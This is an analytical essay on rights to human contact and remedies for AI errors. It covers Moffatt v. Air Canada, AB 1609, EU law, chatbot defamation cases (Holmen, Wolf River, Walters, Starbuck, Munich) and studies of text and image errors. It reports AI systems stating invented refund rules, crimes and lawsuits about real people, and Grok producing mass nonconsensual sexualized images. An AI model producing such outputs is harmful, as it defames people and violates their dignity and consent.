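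In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

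The tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably not a large language model. The same problem is harder to fix in a language model, which has no single scripted answer to correct.

A button for reaching an agent would have done little for Moffatt, who already had a plausible answer. The opt-out works best when the failure is obvious, as when a caller has heard the same menu four times. AB 1609 is well suited to failures like this, which are the kind legislators complained about. As chatbots improve, they will probably get stuck less often, and more of the remaining harm will come from wrong answers that customers believe. The right to ask for a person would then address a shrinking share of the harm, even if every company complied.

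Making the company pay for the wrong answer, as the tribunal did, works better for someone in Moffatt's position because the customer doesn't have to suspect anything during the chat. It also gives the company a reason to check what its chatbot tells people. But Moffatt waited about fifteen months for a few hundred dollars, and many people would have given up. The company could also program the chatbot to bring in an agent when a question involves a refund or a deadline, without waiting for the customer to ask.

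### Rights to human contact in Europe

EU law has no general equivalent of AB 1609. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that the European Commission's review of consumer law identified this as a gap. Companies may not make a chatbot their only contact channel, but consumers dealing with a chatbot have no cross-sector right to demand a person.

Under Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 19, 2026, consumers buying financial services at a distance can request and obtain human intervention when the company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated investment advice. The right applies before the contract and, in justified cases, after it. The help must be in the same language as the company's pre-contract information. This protects people who are still deciding whether to take out a loan or an insurance policy, whom the Californian act may leave out. But the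 directive sets no deadline in minutes, and customers still have to think of asking.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, such as social networks and marketplaces, to give users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. When a user complains about a decision, such as the removal of a post, larger platforms must also have qualified staff supervise the outcome. The Act therefore combines both halves of the principle, a way to contact a person and a review that software cannot carry out alone.

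The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, its main reform of consumer law, on November 11, 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would prohibit all traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. That ban might cover a company that hides its "talk to an agent" button, but it wouldn't require companies to employ human agents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the regulation would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

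### When there was never a human service

All these laws are written as if a business or platform has staff who could do what the chatbot does. The companies behind general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT often have no such staff. Suppose a tenant pastes an eviction notice into ChatGPT and asks how long she has to respond. OpenAI never employed housing lawyers to answer such questions. A law requiring it to provide a lawyer would create a new and probably very expensive legal service rather than preserve an existing one.

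AB 1609 would not give her a lawyer either. It covers help with goods and services that a business sells, so at most a paying subscriber could ask OpenAI for a human agent about a billing problem. Even that is uncertain because the bill excludes services with a free option.

Suppose a city's housing office closes its advice desk and puts an AI assistant on its website instead. The human alternative is easy to identify because the office used to provide it, and tenants can reasonably expect the office to keep some advisers. The duty to offer a human alternative should therefore apply when an organization uses an assistant to deliver something it owes people, and it should fall on that organization, not on the company that built the model.

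The midnight user can therefore do little except close the window. That may be acceptable when she wants a recipe, but it is a poor safeguard if she believes a wrong deadline or is in crisis. The assistant then has to protect her by being accurate, clearly advising her to consult someone else, or transferring her to a person without being asked.

### When the agent reads out the chatbot's answer

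Customer service agents increasingly use software that drafts their replies, so a customer who gives up on a chatbot may reach an agent who reads out an answer from the same model.

CalChamber raised a related question in a second letter, in June 2026. It asked lawmakers to clarify whether a business could satisfy the 15-minute rule by connecting the customer to any live representative, or only to one who could resolve the issue. The final act defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the business. On a plain reading, that includes someone who can't resolve the issue or who gets their answers from a chatbot. The business must tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, but it doesn't have to tell them when an agent is reading answers from one.

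The agent may still add something by asking what the customer meant, noticing that the draft answers a different question, or transferring the call. But if the draft contains an invented refund rule and she has no other source for the rules, she will repeat it, and the customer may believe it more readily because a person said it. To be a real alternative, the agent needs access to the policy itself and the authority to act on it, for example by granting the refund. A legislature could easily require both, and they probably matter more to the customer than whether the wait is 15 or 25 minutes.

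### When the person is less accurate

On some tasks, a person now makes more mistakes than the machine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published by Microsoft in *Science* in October 2026, that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

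The setting favored the system in some ways. The cases were simulations, so nobody had to examine a patient or judge whether a frightened patient was leaving something out. A hospital would also send many of the hardest cases to specialists. Still, the gap on the more typical cases is too large to attribute to rare diseases alone. These results about diagnosis don't show that chatbots are better than human agents at handling refunds.

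The White House wrote that people should not be worse off for opting out. If the Microsoft figures held in practice, a patient with a very hard case who insisted on an unaided generalist would be less than half as likely to get the right diagnosis. Extra staffing would not remove that disadvantage. She might still be entitled to choose the generalist, but she should know the figures first.

Whether the opt-out is still worth having depends on the reason for it. Much of the case for AB 1609 was about accuracy. Its supporters complained that chatbots misunderstand people and fail to solve their problems. That argument gets weaker as chatbots improve, but it still has some force. A chatbot that resolves nine cases out of ten fails one customer in ten, and asking it again may not help that customer. A person can help even if they make more mistakes on average, as long as they make different ones.

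Access is another reason to offer a human alternative. A chatbot can answer every question correctly and still be useless to someone who cannot type, has no smartphone or speaks a language it handles badly. Better software can reduce these problems, but high average accuracy does not show that it has.

Accountability doesn't depend on accuracy either, although it doesn't always require a human agent. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answer, just as it could have for a clerk's. But a person with authority can also make exceptions. If a customer missed a deadline because she was in the hospital, a clerk with that authority can decide that the rule should not apply to her, and can later be asked to justify the decision.

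Dignity is the hardest reason to measure. Someone who has lost a pension or received a cancer diagnosis may want to tell a person about it and have that person respond, even if a machine would give better information. This reason hardly applies to a question about a baggage allowance. Dignity therefore supports a right to speak to a person only in some settings. The Californian act instead sorts companies by revenue, and it exempts hospitals, where the argument from dignity is strongest.

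The unions also want to protect customer service jobs, which becomes more urgent as chatbots improve and threaten more of them. That is a reason to employ people, but it isn't about the customer's interests. Lawmakers who find it persuasive could protect workers directly, for instance through retraining or notice of layoffs, without making customers wait for a person they may not need.

The kind of human alternative a person needs depends on which of these reasons they have. A patient who wants a doctor to explain her diagnosis and take responsibility for the treatment loses nothing if the doctor consults an AI system first, and her diagnosis may be more accurate. A customer who thinks a chatbot has the refund policy wrong needs someone who can check the policy without relying on the chatbot.

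## People harmed by text or images they never asked for

A customer who distrusts a chatbot's answer can look for a person to check it, but someone the chatbot describes to a stranger can't, because she isn't part of the conversation and probably doesn't know it took place. If a stranger turns a woman's photograph into a fake nude, she is in the same position until somebody shows her the picture.

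### Nothing to opt out of and nothing to appeal

Predictive systems also score people who never chose to use them. Benefits claimants, for example, don't ask for a fraud score. But the agency already has a claimant's name and address, so it can notify her, and a reviewer can change the score.

Suppose a landlord types an applicant's name into a chatbot, which falsely replies that she was once evicted for not paying rent. He rents the apartment to someone else and doesn't say why. The company that runs the chatbot has no file on the applicant and doesn't know which person with her name the landlord meant. To notify her, it would have to work out who she is and find her address, which would itself create a privacy problem. It may have a log of the conversation, but the log belongs to the landlord's account. The company also made no decision about her that it could reverse.

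If she hears about the answer and asks the chatbot the same question, she may get a different reply, perhaps a correct one. By then the landlord may have forwarded the first reply to his colleagues. Opting out of using chatbots wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't change the answers landlords get. Keeping her data out of the model's training might not have helped either, since a model can generate a false story about a name that barely appears in its training data.

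### A murder conviction that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim, where the story was set, and has three sons, with an age gap close to the one in the story. These details made it harder to dismiss the answer as a mix-up with another man.

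Holmen found the text only because he asked ChatGPT about himself, and the complaint does not identify anyone else who saw it. He told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that some people think "there is no smoke without fire". When he complained to OpenAI, he got what noyb called a template answer.

The organization, a privacy group based in Vienna, then filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. The complaint relied on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires organizations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. The group asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data, with notice to everyone who had received the output, and suggested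 a fine.

It is hard to prove that ChatGPT gives a particular answer repeatedly and not just once. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes failed attempts to get the story again from ChatGPT and four other chatbots. The group said the answer had been reproducible in other accounts but had not shared its evidence. Without the full chat history, The Decoder could not rule out that Holmen's earlier messages had influenced the reply. None of this disproves his account, because answers vary and OpenAI had since released a model that searches the web. A loan applicant can ask a credit agency for the score it holds, but Holmen had only a saved conversation, and someone who hears about a false answer secondhand may have no record of it.

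### Deleting, filtering and retraining

Deleting the conversation, one of three technical corrections open to a company such as OpenAI, removes one copy of the story. It doesn't change the model, which stores no sentence about Holmen that an engineer could look up and erase.

Fine-tuning does change the model, because engineers train it further on selected examples to make it more likely to answer correctly or reply that it has no information. This might correct the answer to Holmen's question without correcting the answer to a request for a list of notorious Norwegian murderers. The company would also have to retest the correction with each new model.

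A filter blocks certain text before it reaches the user, without changing the model. According to Search Engine Journal, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. By late 2024, ChatGPT would stop with an error message when it had to write his name. This fairly reliably prevented it from repeating the false claim, but it also blocked the fact that Hood had helped to expose the bribery, and anything about other people called Brian Hood.

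Web search is also only a partial remedy. In its complaint, noyb accepted that search might make the same error less likely to recur, since the model can draw on real pages about a person. But a solar company in Minnesota has alleged that Google's search summaries cited real pages and still got the facts wrong.

### Five accounts of one nonexistent lawsuit

In September 2024, employees of the solar installer Wolf River Electric noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, described a lawsuit against the company by Minnesota's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed. The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) reproduces several versions of the false statement.

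| Search | Lawsuit described in the overview |
| --- | --- |
| "wolf river electric lawsuit" | A current case over deceptive sales |
| The same words, on another occasion | A 2022 case against Wolf River and other solar companies |
| The same, plus "Minnesota settlement" | A case against solar lenders, with over $300,000 returned to consumers |
| The same, plus "update today" | A case from April 2022, still going on |
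| "wolf river electric sued by attorney general" | A March 2024 case against solar lenders |

The attorney general did sue other solar companies in 2022 and solar lenders in 2024. Google's summaries apparently added Wolf River to both cases, although it has never been a lender. One summary cited four sources. According to the complaint, two of them never mentioned Wolf River, and none reported a lawsuit against it.

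With human consideration, a reviewer at Google could have opened the four links and found within an hour or so that they didn't support the claim. Correcting the claim would have been harder, because the reviewer would have had to anticipate every search that might produce another version of it. Wolf River's executives tried Google's correction tools without success before they sued, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

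By then the story had spread beyond Google. Wolf River alleged that a Reddit user repeated it in February 2025 and that competitors were telling customers about it. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the claim was false. Some overviews also included a suggestion to contact the attorney general about the company, and Wolf River learned that several customers had filed complaints. If the overviews prompted those complaints, a false report of a lawsuit led to real complaints that a later summary could cite.

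### What the courts have done

Mark Walters, an American radio host, filed what appears to be the first lawsuit alleging defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit that did not involve Walters. ChatGPT described a case called *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun rights foundation. His lawyers pointed out in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that no such case exists.

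In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that ChatGPT warned users it sometimes made mistakes and that the journalist admitted he hadn't believed the summary. Walters therefore lost partly because the journalist, the only known reader, was careful.

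Wolf River's customers were less skeptical. The company also alleged that Google's warning that generative AI was "experimental" appeared only after people clicked "Show more". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's case as much stronger than earlier ones, since the company has evidence of lost business and is apparently not a public figure. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling came ten months after the company sued and did not decide whether the overviews were defamatory.

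A public figure in the United States must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which is difficult when a model composed the statement and no employee read it. Warning the company may help a plaintiff prove this. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss a suit by an activist who says Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Starbuck had complained publicly in 2023, and a Google employee corresponded with him but could not solve the problem. He alleges that Google's legal department then received two written notices, in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. In *Walters*, by contrast, nobody had shown that anyone at OpenAI had a way of knowing the output would probably be false.

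The Delaware ruling only lets Starbuck try to prove his allegations. He will probably struggle to show who read the statements. He has described but not named two people who asked him about such claims, and his lawyer conceded that identifying them could be a problem. His other evidence of readership is a figure of 2,843,917 users, which came from Google's own AI. Google called the figure unreliable, and it may well be another hallucination, but the judge would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

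The Regional Court of Munich went further on May 28, 2026, granting an interim injunction over Google's AI Overviews that connected two local publishers with fraud. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that one overview described a publisher as running subscription scams under changing names. According to ASIS International, Google had not corrected the text after a cease-and-desist letter.

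For two decades, German courts held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the Munich court treated the overview as Google's own content because it is new text rather than a list of other people's pages. Google is therefore directly liable, and each repetition of the claims can cost it up to €250,000. The reasoning resembles that in *Moffatt*, except that the publishers were not Google's customers. It also suits people who don't know what a model generates about them, since the company's responsibility no longer begins with their complaint, though they still have to find out before they can sue.

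### Sexual images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the site's chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the edited pictures publicly in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample. Its count included images of people in underwear or swimwear, so the number of fake nudes was lower.

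On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Several days later it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission and the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, each opened an investigation that month, and California's attorney general sent Grok's developer, xAI, a cease-and-desist letter.

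These victims were better placed than Holmen in one respect, because many could see the picture under their own post and report it. A moderator could usually have recognized the problem quickly. But users made 3 million images in 11 days, about 190 a minute, which is faster than even a large team of moderators would have removed them. The only response that could keep up was to change what the tool would produce.

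### The 48-hour removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic computer-made ones. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such images on request. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process, so the women Grok users targeted in January 2026 could not yet rely on it.

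A victim, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. If it doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission can take action against it, but the removal rules do not let the victim sue.

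The Act does not require a person to look at the request or the image. Software could check that the form is complete, delete the image and search for copies by comparing digital fingerprints. This may be better for a victim than human review, since it is faster and fewer strangers see the image. Human review is more useful when the platform refuses to remove the image, for example because the software did not recognize her in it, but the Act gives her no right to have an employee reconsider.

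The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other digital rights groups objected that the TAKE IT DOWN Act invites wrongful removal. A platform risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image, but the Act shields it from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. US copyright law has a similar takedown process, but it lets the uploader file a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. The Act's removal rules contain neither safeguard. Someone could use a false request to suppress a news photograph or an adult performer's own work.

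The objection is a better reason to add an appeal than to abandon the deadline. Taking a lawful picture offline for a week usually does limited harm, but a fake nude left online for that week may spread to the victim's school or workplace. The human fallback principle was also written for people like the uploader. She has an account, the platform can notify her, and an employee can reverse the one decision it made. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already gives her a way to complain.

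Removal also applies only to images that have been posted. If a classmate makes a fake nude and shows it to others on his phone, there is no post to take down. If he posts it and the victim gets it removed, he can generate another from the same photograph. The new picture is not an identical copy, so she has to send another request, and the platform has another 48 hours to remove it.

### The EU's ban on the tools

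The European Union banned some of the tools themselves in Regulation 2026/1744, which also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell or launch an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

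The ban applies to the "nudification" apps that the White House described in 2022. It also covers general-purpose tools if two conditions hold. First, the images must be a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. Second, the company must lack reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent such images and to correct misuse it observes or hears about. Grok in early January would probably have met the first condition, because many people got such images with a short request.

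Legislators listed examples of safeguards, including training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output, detecting abuse, and letting people report images. Of these, only reporting involves the victim. None requires a person to review each picture, and a company can choose among them as long as the result is adequate.

The ban has two gaps. It excludes realistic images of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are not visible, so it would not cover many of the bikini images that Grok made. It applies to organizations and professionals that use a system for a banned purpose, but not to private individuals acting for personal reasons, because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes them. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate could be liable only under other laws. The regulation leaves national remedies in place, including criminal law and rights over one's own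 image.

### Which remedies would count as effective?

Under the White House's test, an effective fallback changes the result, undoes its past consequences and prevents the error from happening again.

| Remedy | Changes the result | Undoes consequences | Prevents repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion and fine-tuning, as noyb requested | Yes | Only if recipients are told | Partly |
| Filter on a name | Yes, for new answers | No | Mostly, but blocks true statements |
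| Damages for defamation | Not directly | Partly, with money | Only by deterring the company |
| Munich injunction | Yes | No | Yes, for the claims it covers |
| TAKE IT DOWN removal | Yes, on that platform | No | Known identical copies only |
| EU ban | Only through safeguards against reported misuse | No | Yes, if the safeguards work |

Changing a false result is easier than undoing the harm it caused. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely identified him as a sex offender. Search Engine Journal reported that the summary no longer appears. But he had already lost a concert because of it, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

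A company can prevent repetition, but it has to change the system rather than fix one person's case. The EU ban, a filter and the Munich injunction all push the company to do this. Of the three, only the ban can protect people who never learn about the output, because it applies before anyone complains. A similar ban on false statements would be hard to write, because a filter can recognize nudity without knowing anything about the person but cannot tell an invented conviction from a real one without checking the facts.

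These remedies are worst at undoing the consequences. An agency that wrongly stopped a claimant's benefits knows how much it withheld and can pay it back. But Google doesn't know which homeowners chose another installer after reading an overview, and nobody can make a classmate forget a picture. Money helps a business with canceled contracts more than it helps Holmen, who would struggle to put a monetary value on the harm the story did him.

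The most promising idea is noyb's request that recipients be notified, much as newspapers print corrections. OpenAI stores many users' conversations, so it could in principle search them for the false story and send a correction to the accounts that received it. The search would intrude on private chats, and it would miss deleted conversations and anyone who got the story as a screenshot. Automating the search and limiting it to one confirmed falsehood would reduce the intrusion. In the landlord's case, a correction might arrive too late for the apartment, but he could pass it on to the colleagues who had received the original reply.

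## What counts as an error in generated text and images

The human fallback principle provides for a remedy for errors but doesn't define them. Someone has to establish that an output was wrong before anyone can send out a correction. This was easy for the invented murder conviction, and it is usually easy for a fraud flag. It is harder for a summary that misleads the reader without containing a false sentence, or for a picture of a scientist who doesn't exist.

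### When designers fix the right answer in advance

The designers of a predictive system decide what it should predict before they build it, and they test it on past cases whose outcomes they know. Suppose a benefits agency tests its fraud detection program on 10,000 old claims, of which investigators found 200 to be fraudulent. The program flags 300 claims, 150 of them fraudulent, so it has produced 150 false positives (honest claims it flagged) and 50 false negatives (fraudulent claims it missed). The agency now knows that the program misses a quarter of fraudulent claims and flags about 1.5 percent of honest ones. Half the flagged claims are honest, so the agency has good reason to take appeals seriously.

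Relins and Birks point out that an agency can break these rates down by ethnicity, gender or age to see whether the program makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

They argue that open-ended text has no comparable standard. A writer can express the same fact correctly in many ways, so a reviewer can't mark a summary by comparing it word for word with a reference answer. A text can also draw a bad inference from true facts. For example, a summary might correctly state that a claimant opened a second bank account in May and reported no wages in June, then wrongly conclude that she was hiding income when she had lost her job. Even if every sentence is true, the summary can mislead by leaving out her dismissal letter.

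Whether a text is good enough depends on its completeness, framing and relevance as well as its accuracy, and the weight of each varies with the reader's task. A summary that helps a clerk find the right file might be dangerous to rely on when deciding the claim. For this reason, Relins and Birks think that test results from one office are a poor guide to how the same model will do in another. A fraud-detection program's error rate can also vary between offices, but both offices would at least be counting the same kind of error.

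### Five kinds of error in text

A reviewer can say what is wrong with a particular text even though there is no single standard. The examples in the table come from an imaginary benefits office that uses a language model to summarize files and draft letters.

| Error | Example | What a reviewer needs to see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The summary mentions an earlier overpayment, but the file contains none | The file |
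| Omission | The summary leaves out that the claimant cares for her disabled mother | The file, and knowledge of which facts affect the claim |
| Wrong attribution | The summary reports that the claimant said she resigned, but only her employer said so | The file |
| Misleading emphasis | The summary spends a page on two missed appointments and half a sentence on the hospital stay that caused them | The file, and knowledge of the rules on missed appointments |
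| Wrong tone | A letter to a widow begins "Great news! We have closed your husband's claim" | The letter, and some idea of who will read it |

A reviewer who reads only the text will catch a contradiction, such as a letter dated May 3 with a deadline in April, but few of the errors in the table. Omissions are especially easy to miss because every sentence on the page can be correct. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from generated medical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent. *Large language models in healthcare* warns that leaving out a reason not to give a patient a drug may do as much harm as inventing a fact. The Home Office's marking scheme for asylum summaries is weakest on omissions.

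Looking only for false statements would also miss many problems with sources. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to news questions for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Of all the answers, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major inaccuracies, so a check for major inaccuracies alone would have missed more than half of the faulty answers. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 percent since an earlier round, the BBC and EBU reported.

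Errors in generated text also tend to look more plausible than the errors people make. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. About a fifth fixed a name written with the wrong characters for the same sound, a number with too many or too few digits, or a wrong unit or period. Among 620 hallucinations from two existing test sets, they found only one error of these kinds. The models usually replaced a name or number with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another. Researchers had provoked the errors in one of the test sets, so the mix in everyday use may differ. Still, most readers would notice that a record-breakingly heavy man cannot have weighed 635 grams, whereas a sixty-day appeal deadline looks as reasonable as the correct thirty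 days.

Some faults in wording appear only when a reviewer compares many texts. Relins and Birks give the example of a model that describes one ethnic group's behavior as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". A caseworker who reads one summary can't tell whether "aggressive" is unfair, because the person described may have been aggressive. Someone would have to closely read many summaries of similar incidents involving people from different groups. Asking the model about its attitudes is not a reliable substitute. Relins and Birks cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that passed direct tests for prejudice still associated race with criminality in indirect tests.

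### How errors add up in a long text

A low error rate for single statements can make a whole text seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a letter makes 20 factual claims, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and one error doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that every claim is right is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent, so nearly one letter in five would contain an error.

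| Claims in the text | Chance of no error if each claim is 99% reliable | Chance of no error if each claim is 99.9% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

An agency choosing a letter-writing tool should therefore ask whether "99 percent accurate" refers to claims or to letters. A better model may not solve the problem, because it may also write more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributed the difference to the larger number of claims per response. It tested both models on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that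 this newer model makes substantially fewer factual errors than the one before it on the same kind of test.

The assumption that errors are independent often fails, because a language model bases each sentence partly on what it has already written. If a draft letter wrongly gives the claimant sixty days to appeal, the model may then tell her she has time to wait for her tax records. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes a test with short factual questions in which 128 of 600 responses stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it.

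Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that a claim in generated text was between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely to lack factual support if the previous claim was unsupported than if it was supported. This ratio rose with model size, although the larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall. All the models tested were far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots, so the exact ratios may not apply to those chatbots.

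A link of this kind could arise simply because some subjects are harder than others. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested for this and found that earlier errors do cause some of the later ones. They gave models a long string of the letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA and asked them to replace each letter with its partner (A with T, C with G). They then changed some of the earlier letters in a model's answer and had it produce a later one again. Inserting errors made the later letter less likely to be right, even though the correct answer had not changed. Repairing errors made it more likely to be right, but the effect was smaller.

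When errors cluster, fewer letters contain errors, but each faulty letter contains more of them. In 1,000 letters of 20 claims each, a 1 percent error rate produces about 200 errors. If the errors are independent, about 182 letters will contain at least one, and about 82 percent will be clean. If they always came in groups of five within a letter, only 40 letters would be affected, and 96 percent would be clean. For a given error rate, the true share of clean letters is therefore probably higher than 82 percent. A reviewer who finds one error should check the rest of that letter with particular care.

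However, a supplier may have measured the 1 percent on short answers, and the rate can be higher in long ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that models did worse on the same facts when they had to give several in one long response. Amit and colleagues also found that models were more accurate early in an answer than later. The agency would do better to count errors in a sample of its own letters.

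### Errors in a single image

A benefits letter is about a real claim, so a reviewer can compare it with the file, but a picture may have no correct version to compare it with. If someone asks for "a nurse at work", the picture can show an old or young nurse, in any hospital, doing almost anything.

Some errors are nevertheless easy to identify. If a teacher asks for three children on a swing and gets four, she only has to compare the picture with her request. To identify a false depiction of a real event, a reviewer has to know what happened and how the publisher will use the picture. A realistic picture of a flooded city hall is harmless on the cover of a novel, but it is false if a news site presents it as yesterday's storm and the building stayed dry.

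Moderators can often recognize harmful content, such as graphic violence, from the image alone. But when they see a realistic nude, they can't always tell whether the woman in it exists, let alone whether she consented. They may need a complaint from her, which is why the removal process in the TAKE IT DOWN Act begins with one.

### Patterns that one image cannot show

An image generator can also go wrong across many pictures without going wrong in any one of them. Suppose a careers website asks for a picture of a scientist and gets a man. In the United States, 48 percent of scientists are women, so a generator that matched the workforce would draw a man 52 percent of the time. A generator that underrepresented women might draw a man 90 percent of the time. Both are more likely than not to draw a man, so a reviewer who sees only this picture learns very little about whether the generator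 draws too few women.

Ten pictures of men in a row would give the reviewer much stronger evidence. The balanced generator would produce such a batch about once in 700 tries, and the skewed one about once in three. Measuring the size of the skew takes even more pictures. If the true split is even, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points in either direction with ten pictures and about 10 with 100.

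Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Each version produced 100 images for each of 20 occupations, and software classified the apparent sex of each face. Depending on the version, 1 to 18 percent of the scientists were women. Updates did not steadily reduce the overall skew toward men, who made up 77 percent of the images from the two oldest versions, 81 percent from the next and 70 percent from the newest.

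More recent commercial systems have different patterns. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images from descriptions such as "a person" and "someone", using Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Google's model drew women 93.7 percent of the time and OpenAI's drew men 70.6 percent of the time, while about 96 percent of the people each model drew appeared white. The results for OpenAI's model depended heavily on wording. It drew a man for 99 percent of the requests for "a human being" but for only 27.5 percent of those for "someone". Reviewers who each tried only one of these phrases could have reached opposite conclusions about the model.

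Calling a pattern an error also requires deciding what the right pattern would be. Gupta and Brown compared their images with US employment figures, which depend on how broadly one defines a job. Only about 20 percent of physicists are women, against about 75 percent of psychologists. Their result for scientists still holds up fairly well, since even 18 percent is slightly below the figure for physicists. But *BAFIS* (2026), which used German employment statistics and a different set of models, reports no increase in gender bias relative to the workforce. The publisher of a careers website might reasonably reject both baselines and want equal numbers, to interest girls in jobs that few women do now.

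Combining generated images is one way to let people see a pattern across them. *GLEaN* (2026) describes portraits that each blend more than 1,000 images from a single request, such as "a nurse" or "a felon". A blended portrait can reveal that a generator nearly always draws the same kind of person, but it gives no percentages, and viewers must still choose a baseline to compare it with.

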